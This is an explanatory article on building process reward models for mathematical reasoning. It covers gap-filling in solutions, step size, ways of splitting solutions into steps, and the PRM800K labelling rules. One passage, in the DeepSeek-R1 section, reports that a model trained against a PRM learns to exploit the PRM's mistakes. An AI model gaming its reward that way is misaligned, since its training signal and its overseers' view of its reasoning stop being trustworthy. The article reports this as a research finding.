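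Filling also helped with solutions written by a model instead of an expert. The team had Qwen2.5-Instruct-72B solve problems from two training sets, then used CoT-Bridge to insert steps into its solutions, which raised a student model's average score from 55.23% to 58.25%. Models may leave gaps too, or the inserted text may help for another reason. For example, CoT-Bridge is itself a trained mathematics model, so any text it writes may transfer some of its knowledge to the student. That would fit the Llama student's gains from random insertion.

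Length is another possible explanation, since filled solutions are longer and *Mind the Gap* has no condition in which solutions grow by the same amount without extra reasoning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran such a control in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had GPT-4o write solutions at six levels of detail and fine-tuned a small student model, Gemma 2B, on them. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 47.61% with the least detailed solutions, 52.92% with level 5, and 46.62% with the least detailed solutions padded with filler to about the length of level 5. A second benchmark showed the same pattern. Length alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the control used a different student and different data.

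The inserted steps also need to be correct. A process reward model (PRM) gave 83.5% of CoT-Bridge's insertions in NuminaMath a score above 0.9 and 2.1% a score below 0.1. For the untrained 72B model, the shares were 53.5% and 14.8%. A few false steps may hardly affect a student's final answers, but they are a bigger problem for process supervision, because a builder who assumes that every step of a solution with a right answer is correct will label false insertions as correct in the training data. *Mind the Gap* measured final answers and did not train a PRM on filled solutions, so it does not show how much filling helps a PRM judge steps.

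### Models that learn to skip steps

In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that training on shortened solutions can improve a student model under some conditions. They based one of their three tasks on the invented algebra that Blessing and Anderson had used to study step skipping in people. The other two were adding numbers digit by digit and following a series of turns to a final direction.

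Liu and colleagues first trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to solve each problem in a stated number of steps. For addition and directions, they had to include some ready-made shortcuts in the training. Then they asked the model to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps. At first, only 8% of the algebra solutions with one step fewer reached the right answer. They kept the solutions that did, added them to the full solutions and trained again. After five rounds, they trained a new model on the mixture without stating a number of steps.

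On algebra problems like those in training, this model used 2.43 steps on average instead of 3.19 and still got nearly everything right. It also did better on harder problems than a model that had seen only full solutions:

| Harder test | Full solutions only (%) | Full and shortened (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra with 8 or 9 variables | 85.91 | 90.67 |
| Addition with one number of 4 to 7 digits | 0.06 | 13.97 |
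| Directions with 21 to 30 turns | 42.00 | 51.80 |

More training on the full solutions did not produce these gains. The ready-made shortcuts, which dropped or merged steps by simple rules, helped little by themselves, raising accuracy on the addition test from 0.06% to 0.14%.

The model had taken its own shortcuts and still reached the right answer, whereas random deletions are not checked this way. Liu and colleagues also kept every full solution in the training data, while in *Mind the Gap* the shortened solutions replaced the full ones. The two results are compatible if a student model needs to see a step written out until it can skip that step, much as people learn to combine steps with practice. However, the three tasks are artificial and have rigid procedures, so safe shortcuts are easier to find there than in a competition proof.

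### The best number of steps

More steps make each step easier but add places to go wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, turn this trade-off into a formula. Suppose a problem needs T operations and the model divides them over N steps. In each step, the model chooses the wrong sub-problem with probability σ, or chooses the right one and solves it wrongly with probability E. A single error ruins the answer, so the accuracy is

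A(N) = α[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ,

where α does not depend on N. In the simplest version, E = T/(NM), where M stands for the model's capability. The table uses invented numbers: 12 additions, σ = 0.02, α = 1, and two models with M = 24 and M = 96.

| Steps | Additions per step | Weaker model (%) | Stronger model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 49.0 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 54.0 | 84.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 54.5 | 82.8 |
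| 4 | 3 | 54.1 | 81.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 52.6 | 78.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 47.1 | 69.2 |

The weaker model does best with three steps and the stronger one with a single step. The formula also implies that harder problems need more steps. It doesn't account for a model correcting its own errors, which would make long solutions less risky.

Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in existing models. They sampled 60 solutions of varying length to each of 30 hard competition problems. Solutions were most accurate at 14 steps for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and at 4 steps for one with 72 billion. They also trained small models from scratch on long addition problems. A six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length for its size beat a nine-layer model trained on a mixture of lengths.

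Comparing sampled solutions can make short ones look better even if their shortness contributes nothing, because a model tends to write more when an attempt is going badly. *Don't Overthink it* (2025) reports that the shortest of several solutions to a problem was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points on average in mathematics. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, controlled for this tendency in 25 models by pairing a shorter and a longer solution to the same problem, by the same model and with the same plan. The longer solution had at least 1.5 times as many tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). For one Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 before the pairing and roughly zero after it. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer solution was right only half a percentage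 point less often.

So the figures of 14 and 4 steps are a poor guide for preparing data. The training experiment on additions is better evidence because Wu and colleagues set the step size. In Wang and Reid's pairs, the extra text that helped tended to contain checks of earlier work, while restating and elaborating made no difference. This supports filling a gap with the reason for a claim (no number up to 20 is a multiple of 25) rather than repeating the claim.

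Controlled experiments can also favour fine steps. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on compound tasks and tested them on new combinations. Finer steps in the training solutions correlated strongly with better generalization, and models trained only on questions and answers failed badly even with millions of examples.

### Matching the detail to the student

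In *distillation*, a student model trains on solutions from a stronger model, the teacher, which can write them at any level of detail. Chen and colleagues trained seven small students on solutions at different levels of detail. The table shows results for three of them on GSM8K, from the coarsest solutions (level 1) to the finest (level 6).

| Student | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
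| BLOOM 3B | 18.20 | 22.34 | 23.81 | 22.57 | 22.47 | 20.85 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.66 | 52.36 | 53.37 | 52.69 | 53.42 | 53.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.59 | 62.29 | 62.57 | 63.48 | 62.29 | 60.98 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger students benefit from finer steps and that weaker ones do best with a middle level. These rows only partly fit that conclusion. Llama is the strongest of the three but peaks at level 4, and Gemma hardly changes after level 3. All three did worst with the coarsest solutions, which supports filling at least the largest gaps. Two of the three also did worse with the finest solutions than with the middle ones.

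Chen and colleagues also tried human-written solutions. In mathematics, students learned less from these than from model-written ones, even though almost all the human solutions were correct. They suggest this is because people often leave out the step-by-step structure. But human and model solutions also differ in wording and style, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps.

The conclusion about stronger students concerns how much detail a model can learn from, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that stronger models need fewer steps when they solve problems themselves. A weak student may need small steps to solve a problem and still fail to learn a long solution made of them.

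Experiments with the very long solutions of reasoning models show how large this effect can be. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter student scored over 10 points lower on two benchmarks after training on long solutions than after training on short ones, while a 32-billion-parameter student gained about 15 points on average. *MiCoTA* (2025) reports that students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters performed worse after training on long solutions than before it. These solutions contain false starts and checks as well as small steps, so the results don't reflect step size alone. In 2026, researchers blended a reasoning model with an ordinary one to get a teacher that writes solutions of intermediate length. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), students typically do best with an intermediate blend.

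Anyone who fills gaps in expert solutions needs to know which model will be trained on them. The largest student in *Mind the Gap* had 8 billion parameters, and the paper's gains may not carry over to models that can already work out the missing steps.

Later training might make the choice less important. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in the conference version of their paper that reinforcement learning corrects a badly chosen length, since solutions of the right length earn more reward. In their addition task, a model trained on mixed lengths moved towards five-step solutions, which were right 96% of the time, and away from 24-step ones, which were right 68% of the time. But in *Mind the Gap*, reinforcement learning did not erase the effect of the filled data. The Qwen student trained on filled NuminaMath solutions started 5.2 points ahead of its counterpart on a set of 500 competition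 problems and was still 4.2 points ahead after 270 updates.

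## Choosing where one step ends and the next begins

Once a solution contains the reasoning it needs, it must be divided into steps. The methods that need the least computation follow the formatting of the text. More computationally intensive methods train the model to mark its own steps, use a second model to divide the text again, or use the probability the model gave each word.

### Line breaks

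Most researchers split solutions at blank lines because this takes no extra work and models tend to leave a blank line after finishing a piece of reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) tested how well these breaks match the reasoning by sorting paragraphs from reasoning models by the type of mental process they contained, such as deriving a result or organizing information. It found that 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one type, about 16% contained two, and 2% contained more. In a sample of 100 solutions, splitting at sentences instead raised the share of units with a single type from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the number of units per solution from 111.7 to 182.3. Paragraphs therefore rarely mix different types of process, but a labeller may still have to check several claims in one paragraph, since three calculations in a row all count as derivations.

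Models also differ in how they use blank lines. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) applied one blank-line rule to four models and excluded between 0% and 14% of their solutions, depending on the model. Of the 14 solutions the rule excluded in one sample, 13 had fewer than two blank-line units, but all 14 had at least two units when split at single line breaks. The rule also allowed at most eight steps, to limit computation, so in a long solution everything after the seventh boundary became one very long step.

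Small changes to the rule help. *Reasoning Jury* counts a blank line as a boundary only if it follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Lines of algebra and code rarely end that way, so a derivation or program containing blank lines is more likely to stay in one piece. *Thought-Aware KV Cache Compaction for Reasoning via Adaptive Attention Matching* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory used by long solutions, merges neighbouring segments that are shorter than a set minimum. Neither change helps with the human solution for 20!, which is a single paragraph.

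### Steps that the model marks itself

Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by training their generator to write one step per line. According to *PDCR* (2026), other teams fine-tune models to write labels such as "Step 1:" and "Step 2:". Prompting requires no fine-tuning. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026), for example, prompts the model to put each step between numbered tags. *TRACES* notes that prompting for markers adds tokens and that the model can make mistakes because it was never trained to write markers.

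Training a generator to mark its steps makes the boundaries easy to find, but someone still has to choose the step size, because the generator copies the step size in its training examples. The method also works only for solutions that the builder generates, since an expert's solution from a textbook doesn't have these markers.

Some models already divide their solutions with headings. *ExpRL* (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that put at least one "###" heading in about 98.3% of its solutions. The team cut solutions at the headings, had a judging model score the parts against a reference solution, and trained Qwen3 on these scores. After training, many solutions had one heading or none, which left few places to cut. The team attributes this to the length limit used in training, since solutions over the limit got no reward. The headings remained in a run without the limit,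 but that run also used a different variant of the model, so the limit may not be the only cause. Anyone who uses a model's formatting to separate steps should therefore check that the formatting survives training.

### Fixed lengths

A program can also start a new step after a fixed number of tokens, which works for any text and makes the number of steps predictable. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) does this with a cap on the number of steps, rather than splitting at sentence ends or at words such as "wait" and "therefore". *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) instead splits at tokens from a predefined list.

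The disadvantage is that a boundary can fall anywhere. If a solution correctly states that 200,000 = 2·10⁵ but the step ends just before the exponent, the step ends with "200,000 = 2·10", which is false. Zheng and colleagues describe this problem for rigid cutting rules in general, where a PRM may give sound reasoning a low score because the cut came at an awkward place. *Stepwise Penalization* is less vulnerable to this problem because it scores a step by how much it raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer, which can be computed after any token, even mid-sentence.

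### Re-cutting by a language model

A language model can read the whole solution and divide it by meaning, even when the solution is a single paragraph. But the prompt has to specify how large the steps should be, and teams give opposite instructions. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) asks for one step per reasoning action, including every repetition, check and hesitation, and forbids merging similar steps. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) asks for related steps to be merged and the number of steps to be kept under control, which makes its division much coarser.

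Another risk is that the model changes the text. The *SCOPE-RL* prompt forbids simplifying or judging the reasoning, but it also requires a description of what the solver is doing at each moment, which can differ from the original. If the original contains the error 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ and the description only mentions "factoring 200,000 into primes", a labeller who sees the description can't find the error. *Reasoning Jury* mentions a safer variant, in which the model only inserts markers into the text. A program can then delete the markers and check that the remaining text matches the original.

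### Cutting where the model is unsure

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveStep*, place boundaries at the points where the model was least sure what to write next. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a problem q and a solution with tokens s₁, s₂, …, the *confidence* at position i is

cᵢ = p(sᵢ | π, q, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁),

which is the probability that the model π gave to the token it actually wrote. A step ends with each token whose confidence is below a threshold τ.

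Suppose a model writes "So 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴" with these invented confidences, and τ is 0.3:

| Token | So | 200,000 | = | 2 | ⁵ | · | 10 | ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 |

AdaptiveStep makes two cuts here. The one after the exponent 5 is useful because the solution is about to go wrong there. The equation could still be completed correctly, as 200,000 = 2⁵·6,250, but few continuations are likely to complete it that way. The cut after "So" is much less useful, since the model may only have been choosing between "So" and "Then", which doesn't affect the mathematics.

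Liu and colleagues set the threshold τ so that 2% of all tokens fall below it. They justify the number by citing Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* for the claim that deep thinking makes up 2% of human thinking. Even if true, that claim is no reason to end a step at 2% of a language model's tokens, and the paper doesn't compare other percentages. AdaptiveStep places the step boundaries automatically, but the builder still decides how many there are by choosing the percentage. Raising it to 4% would roughly double the number of steps to label.

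The same threshold applies to the whole collection of solutions, so a solution gets more cuts if the model's confidence was lower while writing it. In the main mathematics data, solutions averaged about 200 tokens and four low-confidence tokens.

### Which tokens have low confidence

Liu and colleagues argue that line breaks are poor boundaries because only 2.7% of low-confidence tokens are line breaks. That number comes from solutions by a Mistral model. They also analysed solutions by a Llama model, with a different result:

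| Type of token | Mistral: all tokens (%) | Mistral: low-confidence tokens (%) | Llama: all tokens (%) | Llama: low-confidence tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | 3.85 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 6.69 |
| Formulas | 3.85 | 21.03 | 3.70 | 20.24 |
| Conjunctions | 20.51 | 29.00 | 20.99 | 23.48 |
| Nouns | 15.38 | 11.01 | 14.82 | 7.35 |

In the Mistral data, line breaks were less likely than the average token to have low confidence, but in the Llama data they were more than twice as likely. Both models often had low confidence inside formulas, which supports the idea that important choices happen in the middle of a line.

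The count also covers only the line-break token, and a model can assign high probability to a line break but low probability to the word that follows it. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that low-probability tokens were most prominent at the beginnings of sentences. If the first word of a line has low confidence, AdaptiveStep cuts just after that word and the line-break rule cuts just before it, so the two boundaries are one token apart. The two methods may therefore agree more often than the 2.7% suggests.

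Conjunctions are the largest group in both datasets. Liu and colleagues infer from this that models have difficulty with transitions between thoughts, but some of the uncertainty is probably about wording. *ETR* (2026), a paper on shortening models' reasoning, similarly measures uncertainty over whole steps separated by blank lines, on the grounds that changes from one token to the next mainly reflect word choice.

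*EntroCoT* (2026) also cuts at uncertain positions, but it measures uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It spaces the cuts far apart so that they do not all fall in one difficult passage. According to *TRACES*, entropy-based cuts often fall between equations, and they require access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. For an expert's solution, a builder could have an open model compute the probability of each token. Low probabilities might then mark gaps in the solution, but Liu and colleagues tested only model-written solutions.

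### What AdaptiveStep gained

Liu and colleagues ran eight rollouts from each step and labelled the step good if any of them succeeded. They trained two mathematics PRMs on these labels. ASPRM-L is based on Llama 3.1 8B and ASPRM-M on Mistral 7B. They compared these with two published PRMs that score solutions at line breaks, ER-PRM and the one from *MATH-SHEPHERD*.

In best-of-N, ASPRM-L did best in three of the four combinations of solution generator and benchmark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries, though, because the published PRMs were trained on different solutions and problems, and their labels came from different numbers of rollouts or different models. A cleaner test would be to cut the same solutions at line breaks and train another PRM on them.

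Liu and colleagues varied the positions at which trained PRMs score a solution. The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A solution's overall score is the lowest of its scores at the chosen positions.

| PRM | Base model | Usual positions | Accuracy at usual positions (%) | Accuracy at five random positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPRM-L | Llama | Low-confidence tokens | 90.45 | 90.22 |
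| ER-PRM | Llama | Line breaks | 88.70 | 87.71 |
| ASPRM-M | Mistral | Low-confidence tokens | 85.82 | 86.96 |
| MATH-SHEPHERD | Mistral | Line breaks | 86.50 | 86.20 |

ASPRM-M did better at random positions than at the low-confidence ones that AdaptiveStep selects. Liu and colleagues see this as a strength, since a PRM trained at many kinds of positions can also judge new ones. But it also suggests that low-confidence tokens are not especially good places to score a finished solution. The difference of 1.14 points is 15 of the 1,319 test problems and may be due to chance. Across the four PRMs, using random positions changed the result by little more than a point at most. At the usual positions, the AdaptiveStep model did better than the other Llama-based PRM but worse than the other Mistral-based one, so the results do not consistently favour either way of dividing solutions into steps.

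The second test was *guided decoding*, in which the PRM helps choose tokens as the model writes the solution. Whenever the most likely next token has a probability below τ, the PRM scores the text with each of several likely tokens added, and the model continues with the highest-scoring one. The table shows accuracy in percent, including on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Generator and benchmark | No guidance | MATH-SHEPHERD | ER-PRM | ASPRM-M | ASPRM-L |
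|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 77.33 | 79.53 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 82.56 | 83.47 |
| Mistral, MATH500 | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 26.80 | 28.60 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 41.20 | 42.00 |

The paper reports relative gains of 3.15% and 14.4% for ASPRM-L with the Mistral generator, or 2.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Both AdaptiveStep models improved on unguided generation in all four rows, while the line-break PRMs sometimes made it worse. This is better evidence for AdaptiveStep than the best-of-N results, but the test favors AdaptiveStep because guided decoding requires scores in the middle of a line, and the other two PRMs were trained to score at the ends of lines. The results show that a PRM should be trained on the kinds of positions it will later score.

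AdaptiveStep also reduces the number of rollouts needed to label code. Answers in the team's collection of programming problems averaged 14.4 lines, but AdaptiveStep divided them into an average of only 5.69 steps. At eight rollouts per step, that is about 46 rollouts per answer, compared with 115 if each line were a step. The PRM trained on these steps raised the share of held-out problems solved from 26.28% to 37.71% with best-of-64, but only to 28.00% with guided decoding, a gain of three problems out of 175.

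### Long solutions with false starts

The solutions in the AdaptiveStep experiments were short. Reasoning models write far more, and they often abandon an approach or go back to correct a mistake. *Believe Your Model* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 15,322 tokens and 66 blank-line steps per solution across five benchmarks. On one mathematics competition it averaged 154 steps, so eight rollouts per step would mean 1,232 rollouts per solution. Many of these steps may be fragments, such as a remark that something looks wrong. AdaptiveStep with its 2% threshold would divide the average solution even more finely, since 2% of 15,322 tokens is about 306 cuts.

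*Beyond the First Error* addresses this by combining two of the methods above. The paper reports finding no open model that both wrote long reasoning and separated its steps by meaning. The researchers therefore took about 2,000 long solutions, replaced all line breaks with spaces and had language models divide the text again, a procedure that others also use to prepare test sets. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. The fine-tuned model marks meaningful steps as it writes, so new solutions do not need to be divided again.

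Merging related steps can hide an error that the solution corrects a few lines later. Yang and colleagues want their PRM to learn that a step building on an error is wrong and a step correcting it is right, so the error and its correction must be in separate steps. Their experiments do not show how much the new boundaries help, because when they compared their labels with rollout labels, both sets came from solutions by the same generator and only the labels differed.

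*Believe Your Model* compares splitting rules directly, though for a different purpose. Its method tracks the model's average confidence in each step and, if confidence falls far enough below its recent level, inserts the word "wait" to make the model reconsider. The splitting rule determines where these checks happen. The researchers tried seven rules with the DeepSeek model, sampling 64 solutions per question. The table gives average accuracy over all questions, then separately for the four mathematics competitions and for GPQA-D, a set of graduate-level science questions.

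| Where a step ends | All questions (%) | Mathematics (%) | GPQA-D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 67.06 | 74.2 | 62.71 |
| Single line break | 65.95 | 73.4 | 61.43 |
| High-entropy token | 63.06 | 72.4 | 57.37 |
| Every 256 tokens | 62.97 | 73.3 | 56.69 |
| Every 512 tokens | 62.71 | 73.3 | 56.32 |
| Every 1,024 tokens | 64.99 | 73.0 | 60.11 |
| Every 2,048 tokens | 62.70 | 72.0 | 57.07 |

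Splitting at blank lines did best overall, and splitting at high-entropy tokens did worse than using either kind of line break. The high-entropy rule made steps too short, so the researchers had to set a minimum of 200 tokens per step. Most of the differences come from GPQA-D, which supplies 198 of the 318 questions. In mathematics, blank lines beat single line breaks and 256-token steps by less than a point.

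The ranking may not apply to PRMs, because the experiment did not train one. The rules also differ in how often they lead the method to insert "wait", so the table mixes the effects of where the checks happen and how often the method intervenes. Still, for long mathematical solutions, the table gives little reason to replace blank lines with a more complicated rule.

### Code and agent work

In code, the correctness of a line often depends on the next one. This Python function counts the factors of 5 in n!, where `//` means division without the remainder:

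```
def count_fives(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        n = n // 5
        total = total + n
    return total
```

For n = 20, the correct program returns 4. If a programmer swaps the two lines inside the loop, it returns 24, even though the correct program needs both lines. Someone labelling line by line has to decide which of the two is wrong, while someone labelling the loop as a single step can mark the whole loop wrong. In this case, dividing the program by its structure works better than dividing it by line.

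AdaptiveStep can also cut inside a line, because its low-confidence tokens include words such as `if` and `while` and operators in the middle of an expression. A program that stops after `while` cannot run, so tests cannot check it, but a model can continue from there to produce a rollout label. *ExpRL* reports a related problem with scoring code by comparing it with a reference solution. Partial credit is difficult to assign because incomplete code may not compile and a correct program can look very different from the reference.

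Liu and colleagues suggest that models are less sure when planning code than when writing it, because 80% of the low-confidence tokens were in comments. They state that comments make up only 19% of all tokens, but in their table comments make up 74% of the tokens and 20% of the lines. If the table is right, comments have only slightly more low-confidence tokens than their length would predict, and the evidence for the claim about planning is weak.

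*ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026), which speeds up reasoning by having a small model draft steps for a larger one, ends a step at a blank line in both mathematics and code. In code, a blank line may separate two functions or fall in the middle of a loop, depending on the programmer's style.

Step boundaries are more obvious for agents, which use tools such as a search engine, because the model has to stop and wait for the result of each action. In a common format called ReAct, the model writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, such as search results. *Believe Your Model* mentions that earlier work used this full cycle as a unit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that a PRM can score each step directly where the format already separates them. But the steps can vary greatly in size, since one turn may contain a single search and another pages of reasoning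 before a search.

Models don't always follow the format required to mark their steps. *LeTS* (2025), a method for training search agents, gives no step rewards to outputs that break it, because their steps are hard to separate reliably.

### Whether general reasoning has steps

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek raised more basic objections in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which lists PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The paper says that it is hard to define a fine step in general reasoning or to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, and that a model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes. The team trained its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and for mathematics it rewarded correct final answers without judging the steps. The first model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition during training. The team agreed that PRMs are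 good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and added that its own failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) later had similar trouble. It tried splitting solutions at sentence ends, line breaks and explicit step tags, combined with several ways of scoring the steps, but none gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets. Since all three boundaries failed, the definition of a step was probably not the main obstacle. The researchers thought the scoring mattered more, because a reward that made sense for linear algebra did not suit logical inference. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) also casts some doubt on DeepSeek's concession about ranking. It found that existing PRMs gave little or no benefit when choosing among solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, and could do worse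 than a majority vote.

One reply to the objection is that a PRM does not need a definition of a step that works for all reasoning. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* defines a PRM as a function that takes a solution and returns both a division into pieces and a score for each piece. An ORM is the special case with only one piece. On this definition, no division is correct in itself, and a builder can choose whichever one makes the scores most useful. DeepSeek itself did this in another experiment, prompting a model to tag its reasoning steps so that a search could explore alternatives. That experiment ran into other problems, including the enormous number of possible continuations.

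Researchers can also let training determine the step boundaries. Zheng and colleagues propose that models learn special tokens to mark the ends of their own steps. PRIME, described in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), trains a PRM from outcome labels alone, so nobody has to divide solutions into steps for labelling.

The seriousness of the objection depends on what the labels mean. Rollout labels do not require a definition of a step, because any prefix has a success probability, even one that stops in the middle of an equation. Correctness labels do require one, because a labeller can judge a claim only once it is complete. If a solution is cut off after "200,000 = 2⁵", a model can still continue it to produce a rollout label, but a person has no finished statement to judge.

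## Writing the rules by which people label steps

Labelling instructions rarely mention step size, but they largely determine which sizes earn a good label, because they set how much unexplained reasoning labellers should accept in one step and how little progress deserves credit. For example, "200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵" is a complete claim that a labeller can judge, but the labeller needs the instructions to know whether to accept it without any working shown.

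The best-known example is the set of instructions for PRM800K, which OpenAI published with the dataset in 2023. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After they removed quality-control labels and labels from tasks a labeller could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the team did not want to bias them towards one method. They rated each step great, okay or bad, which Lightman and colleagues call positive, neutral and negative.

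### The 30-second rule

Under the instructions, a great step had to be correct, verifiable, appropriate to what came before and insightful. A step was verifiable if a labeller could confirm it within about 30 seconds. Labellers could use a calculator for simple arithmetic and look up a theorem if a quick web search would find it. If they felt they needed pencil and paper, they were to mark the step bad for being poorly explained, even if it was true.

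The rule limits how long a step takes to check, which can differ a lot from the amount of reasoning behind it. Finding the factorization 8,633 = 89·97 by hand takes a while, but a calculator confirms it in seconds. The claim that 8,629 is prime is just as short, but a labeller with only a calculator would have to try the 24 primes up to 89, which takes well over 30 seconds. The first sentence of the human solution for 20! leaves out four moves but passes easily, because a labeller only has to multiply 2⁶ by 5⁵.

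The limit also depends on the labeller. The instructions allow more time to labellers who are rusty in the problem's area, such as trigonometry or number theory, and let them decide how much. A number theorist could accept a step at a glance that someone who last saw the subject at school would label bad.

There are good practical reasons for the rule. At 30 seconds each, 800,000 labels already take about 6,700 hours, and a labeller who cannot check a step quickly may be tempted to guess. But under the rule, "bad" can mean either that a step is false or that it is true but too large to check. A PRM trained on these labels learns to give both kinds of step a low score, so it could mark down an expert's solution that contains no error. The rule may also explain some of the disagreement that Xie and colleagues found between PRM800K and rollout labels, since a model can often reach the right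 answer from a true step that a labeller found hard to verify.

### Correct steps that add too little

At the other end of the scale, a step is "okay" if it is correct and reasonable but contributes almost nothing, such as repeating an earlier fact or saying that the problem is hard. A step can also be "okay" because it stalls, which the instructions illustrate with finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The first two rows below come from that example, and the other two apply the same rules to larger steps.

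| Step | Rating |
|---|---|
| "2¹ = 2, ends in 2", then the same for the next few powers | Great |
| The same for later powers, starting somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ | Okay |
| "The last digits repeat 2, 4, 8, 6, and 10,000 is a multiple of 4, so the answer is 6" | Great |
| "The answer is 6", with no reasoning before it | Bad |

The lines for 2³ and 2⁹ contain the same amount of reasoning, but the pattern is already visible by the line for 2⁹. Whether a step is too small therefore depends on the steps before it and on where the step boundaries fall. If a model wrote the first nine powers as one step, a labeller would give them a single rating, probably "great", but if it wrote each power as a separate step, the last few might only be rated "okay".

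Labellers had to use their own judgment in many cases. Under the instructions, they could label the statement that n! = 1·2·…·n "great", because remembering the definition is a first step towards a solution, or "okay", because everyone knows it. Step 4 of the model's solution for 20! is such a statement.

The two rules reserve the top rating for steps small enough for one kind of labeller to check in half a minute and large enough for that person to notice progress. The upper limit matters much more, because a step that is too large is rated bad and so marked as an error, whereas a step that is too small is rated neutral, which the team counted as positive when it scored whole solutions. The paper describes the neutral label in two ways. Its appendix agrees with the instructions, but its main text says that neutral indicates ambiguity, for example in a subtly misleading step.

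### Endless neutral steps

Lightman and colleagues collected the labels in two phases. In phase 1, the model generated several alternatives for each step and the labeller rated all of them. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive alternative, or from a neutral one if none was positive. If all were negative, the labeller could write one.

This procedure had no good way to handle steps that were too small. A neutral step was enough to keep the solution going, so some solutions got stuck in long sequences of reasonable remarks that made "frustratingly slow progress". Others kept producing negative steps and needed constant help. The alternatives were often repetitive too, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team stopped using the procedure after collecting about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset.

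In phase 2, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers stopped at the first negative step. The team gives two reasons for this rule. First, it kept the labelling work similar to that of judging whether a whole solution is correct, because a person with no answer to check against has to look for the first mistake anyway. Second, it simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because process supervision added only the location of that mistake.

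The team also changed which solutions people saw, mostly choosing ones with wrong answers that its current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In a smaller experiment where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, choosing solutions this way achieved the same performance with about 2.6 times less data.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly (%) | 85.1 | 13.2 |
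| Correct steps (%) | 58.6 | 74.1 |

Phase 2 has far fewer correct solutions but more correct steps, probably because labellers approved every step up to the first error and then stopped. Stopping there makes the balance of the labels depend on step size. Suppose an error comes just after the 60% mark of a solution. If the solution has five equal steps, the labeller approves three and rejects one. If it has 20, they approve 12 and reject one, so the share of approvals rises from 75% to 92% although the reasoning is the same.

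Stopping at the first step marked bad also makes the 30-second rule more harmful. If that step is correct but hard to check, the labeller still stops there, and a real error later in the solution gets no label.

The record for the 20! problem shows that the labeller spent 278 seconds rating only the first two of the 16 steps and five versions of the third, or about 40 seconds per rating. That time includes reading the problem and may also include other work the instructions asked for after an error, such as judging explanations of what had gone wrong.

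Before phase 2, every labeller took a 30-question screening test in which the researchers had marked the steps that one could reasonably call incorrect. The researchers admitted only people who agreed with these marks at least 75% of the time. They then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each of the ten rounds of labelling and removed labellers whose performance fell too far. The test therefore measured both mathematical skill and agreement with the researchers about how much explanation a step needs.

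In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) said that the labels were so expensive that the team could run the full process only once. The team did not collect a second set of labels under a different limit, such as two minutes, so the effect of the 30-second rule on the finished PRM is unknown.

### Grade-school problems

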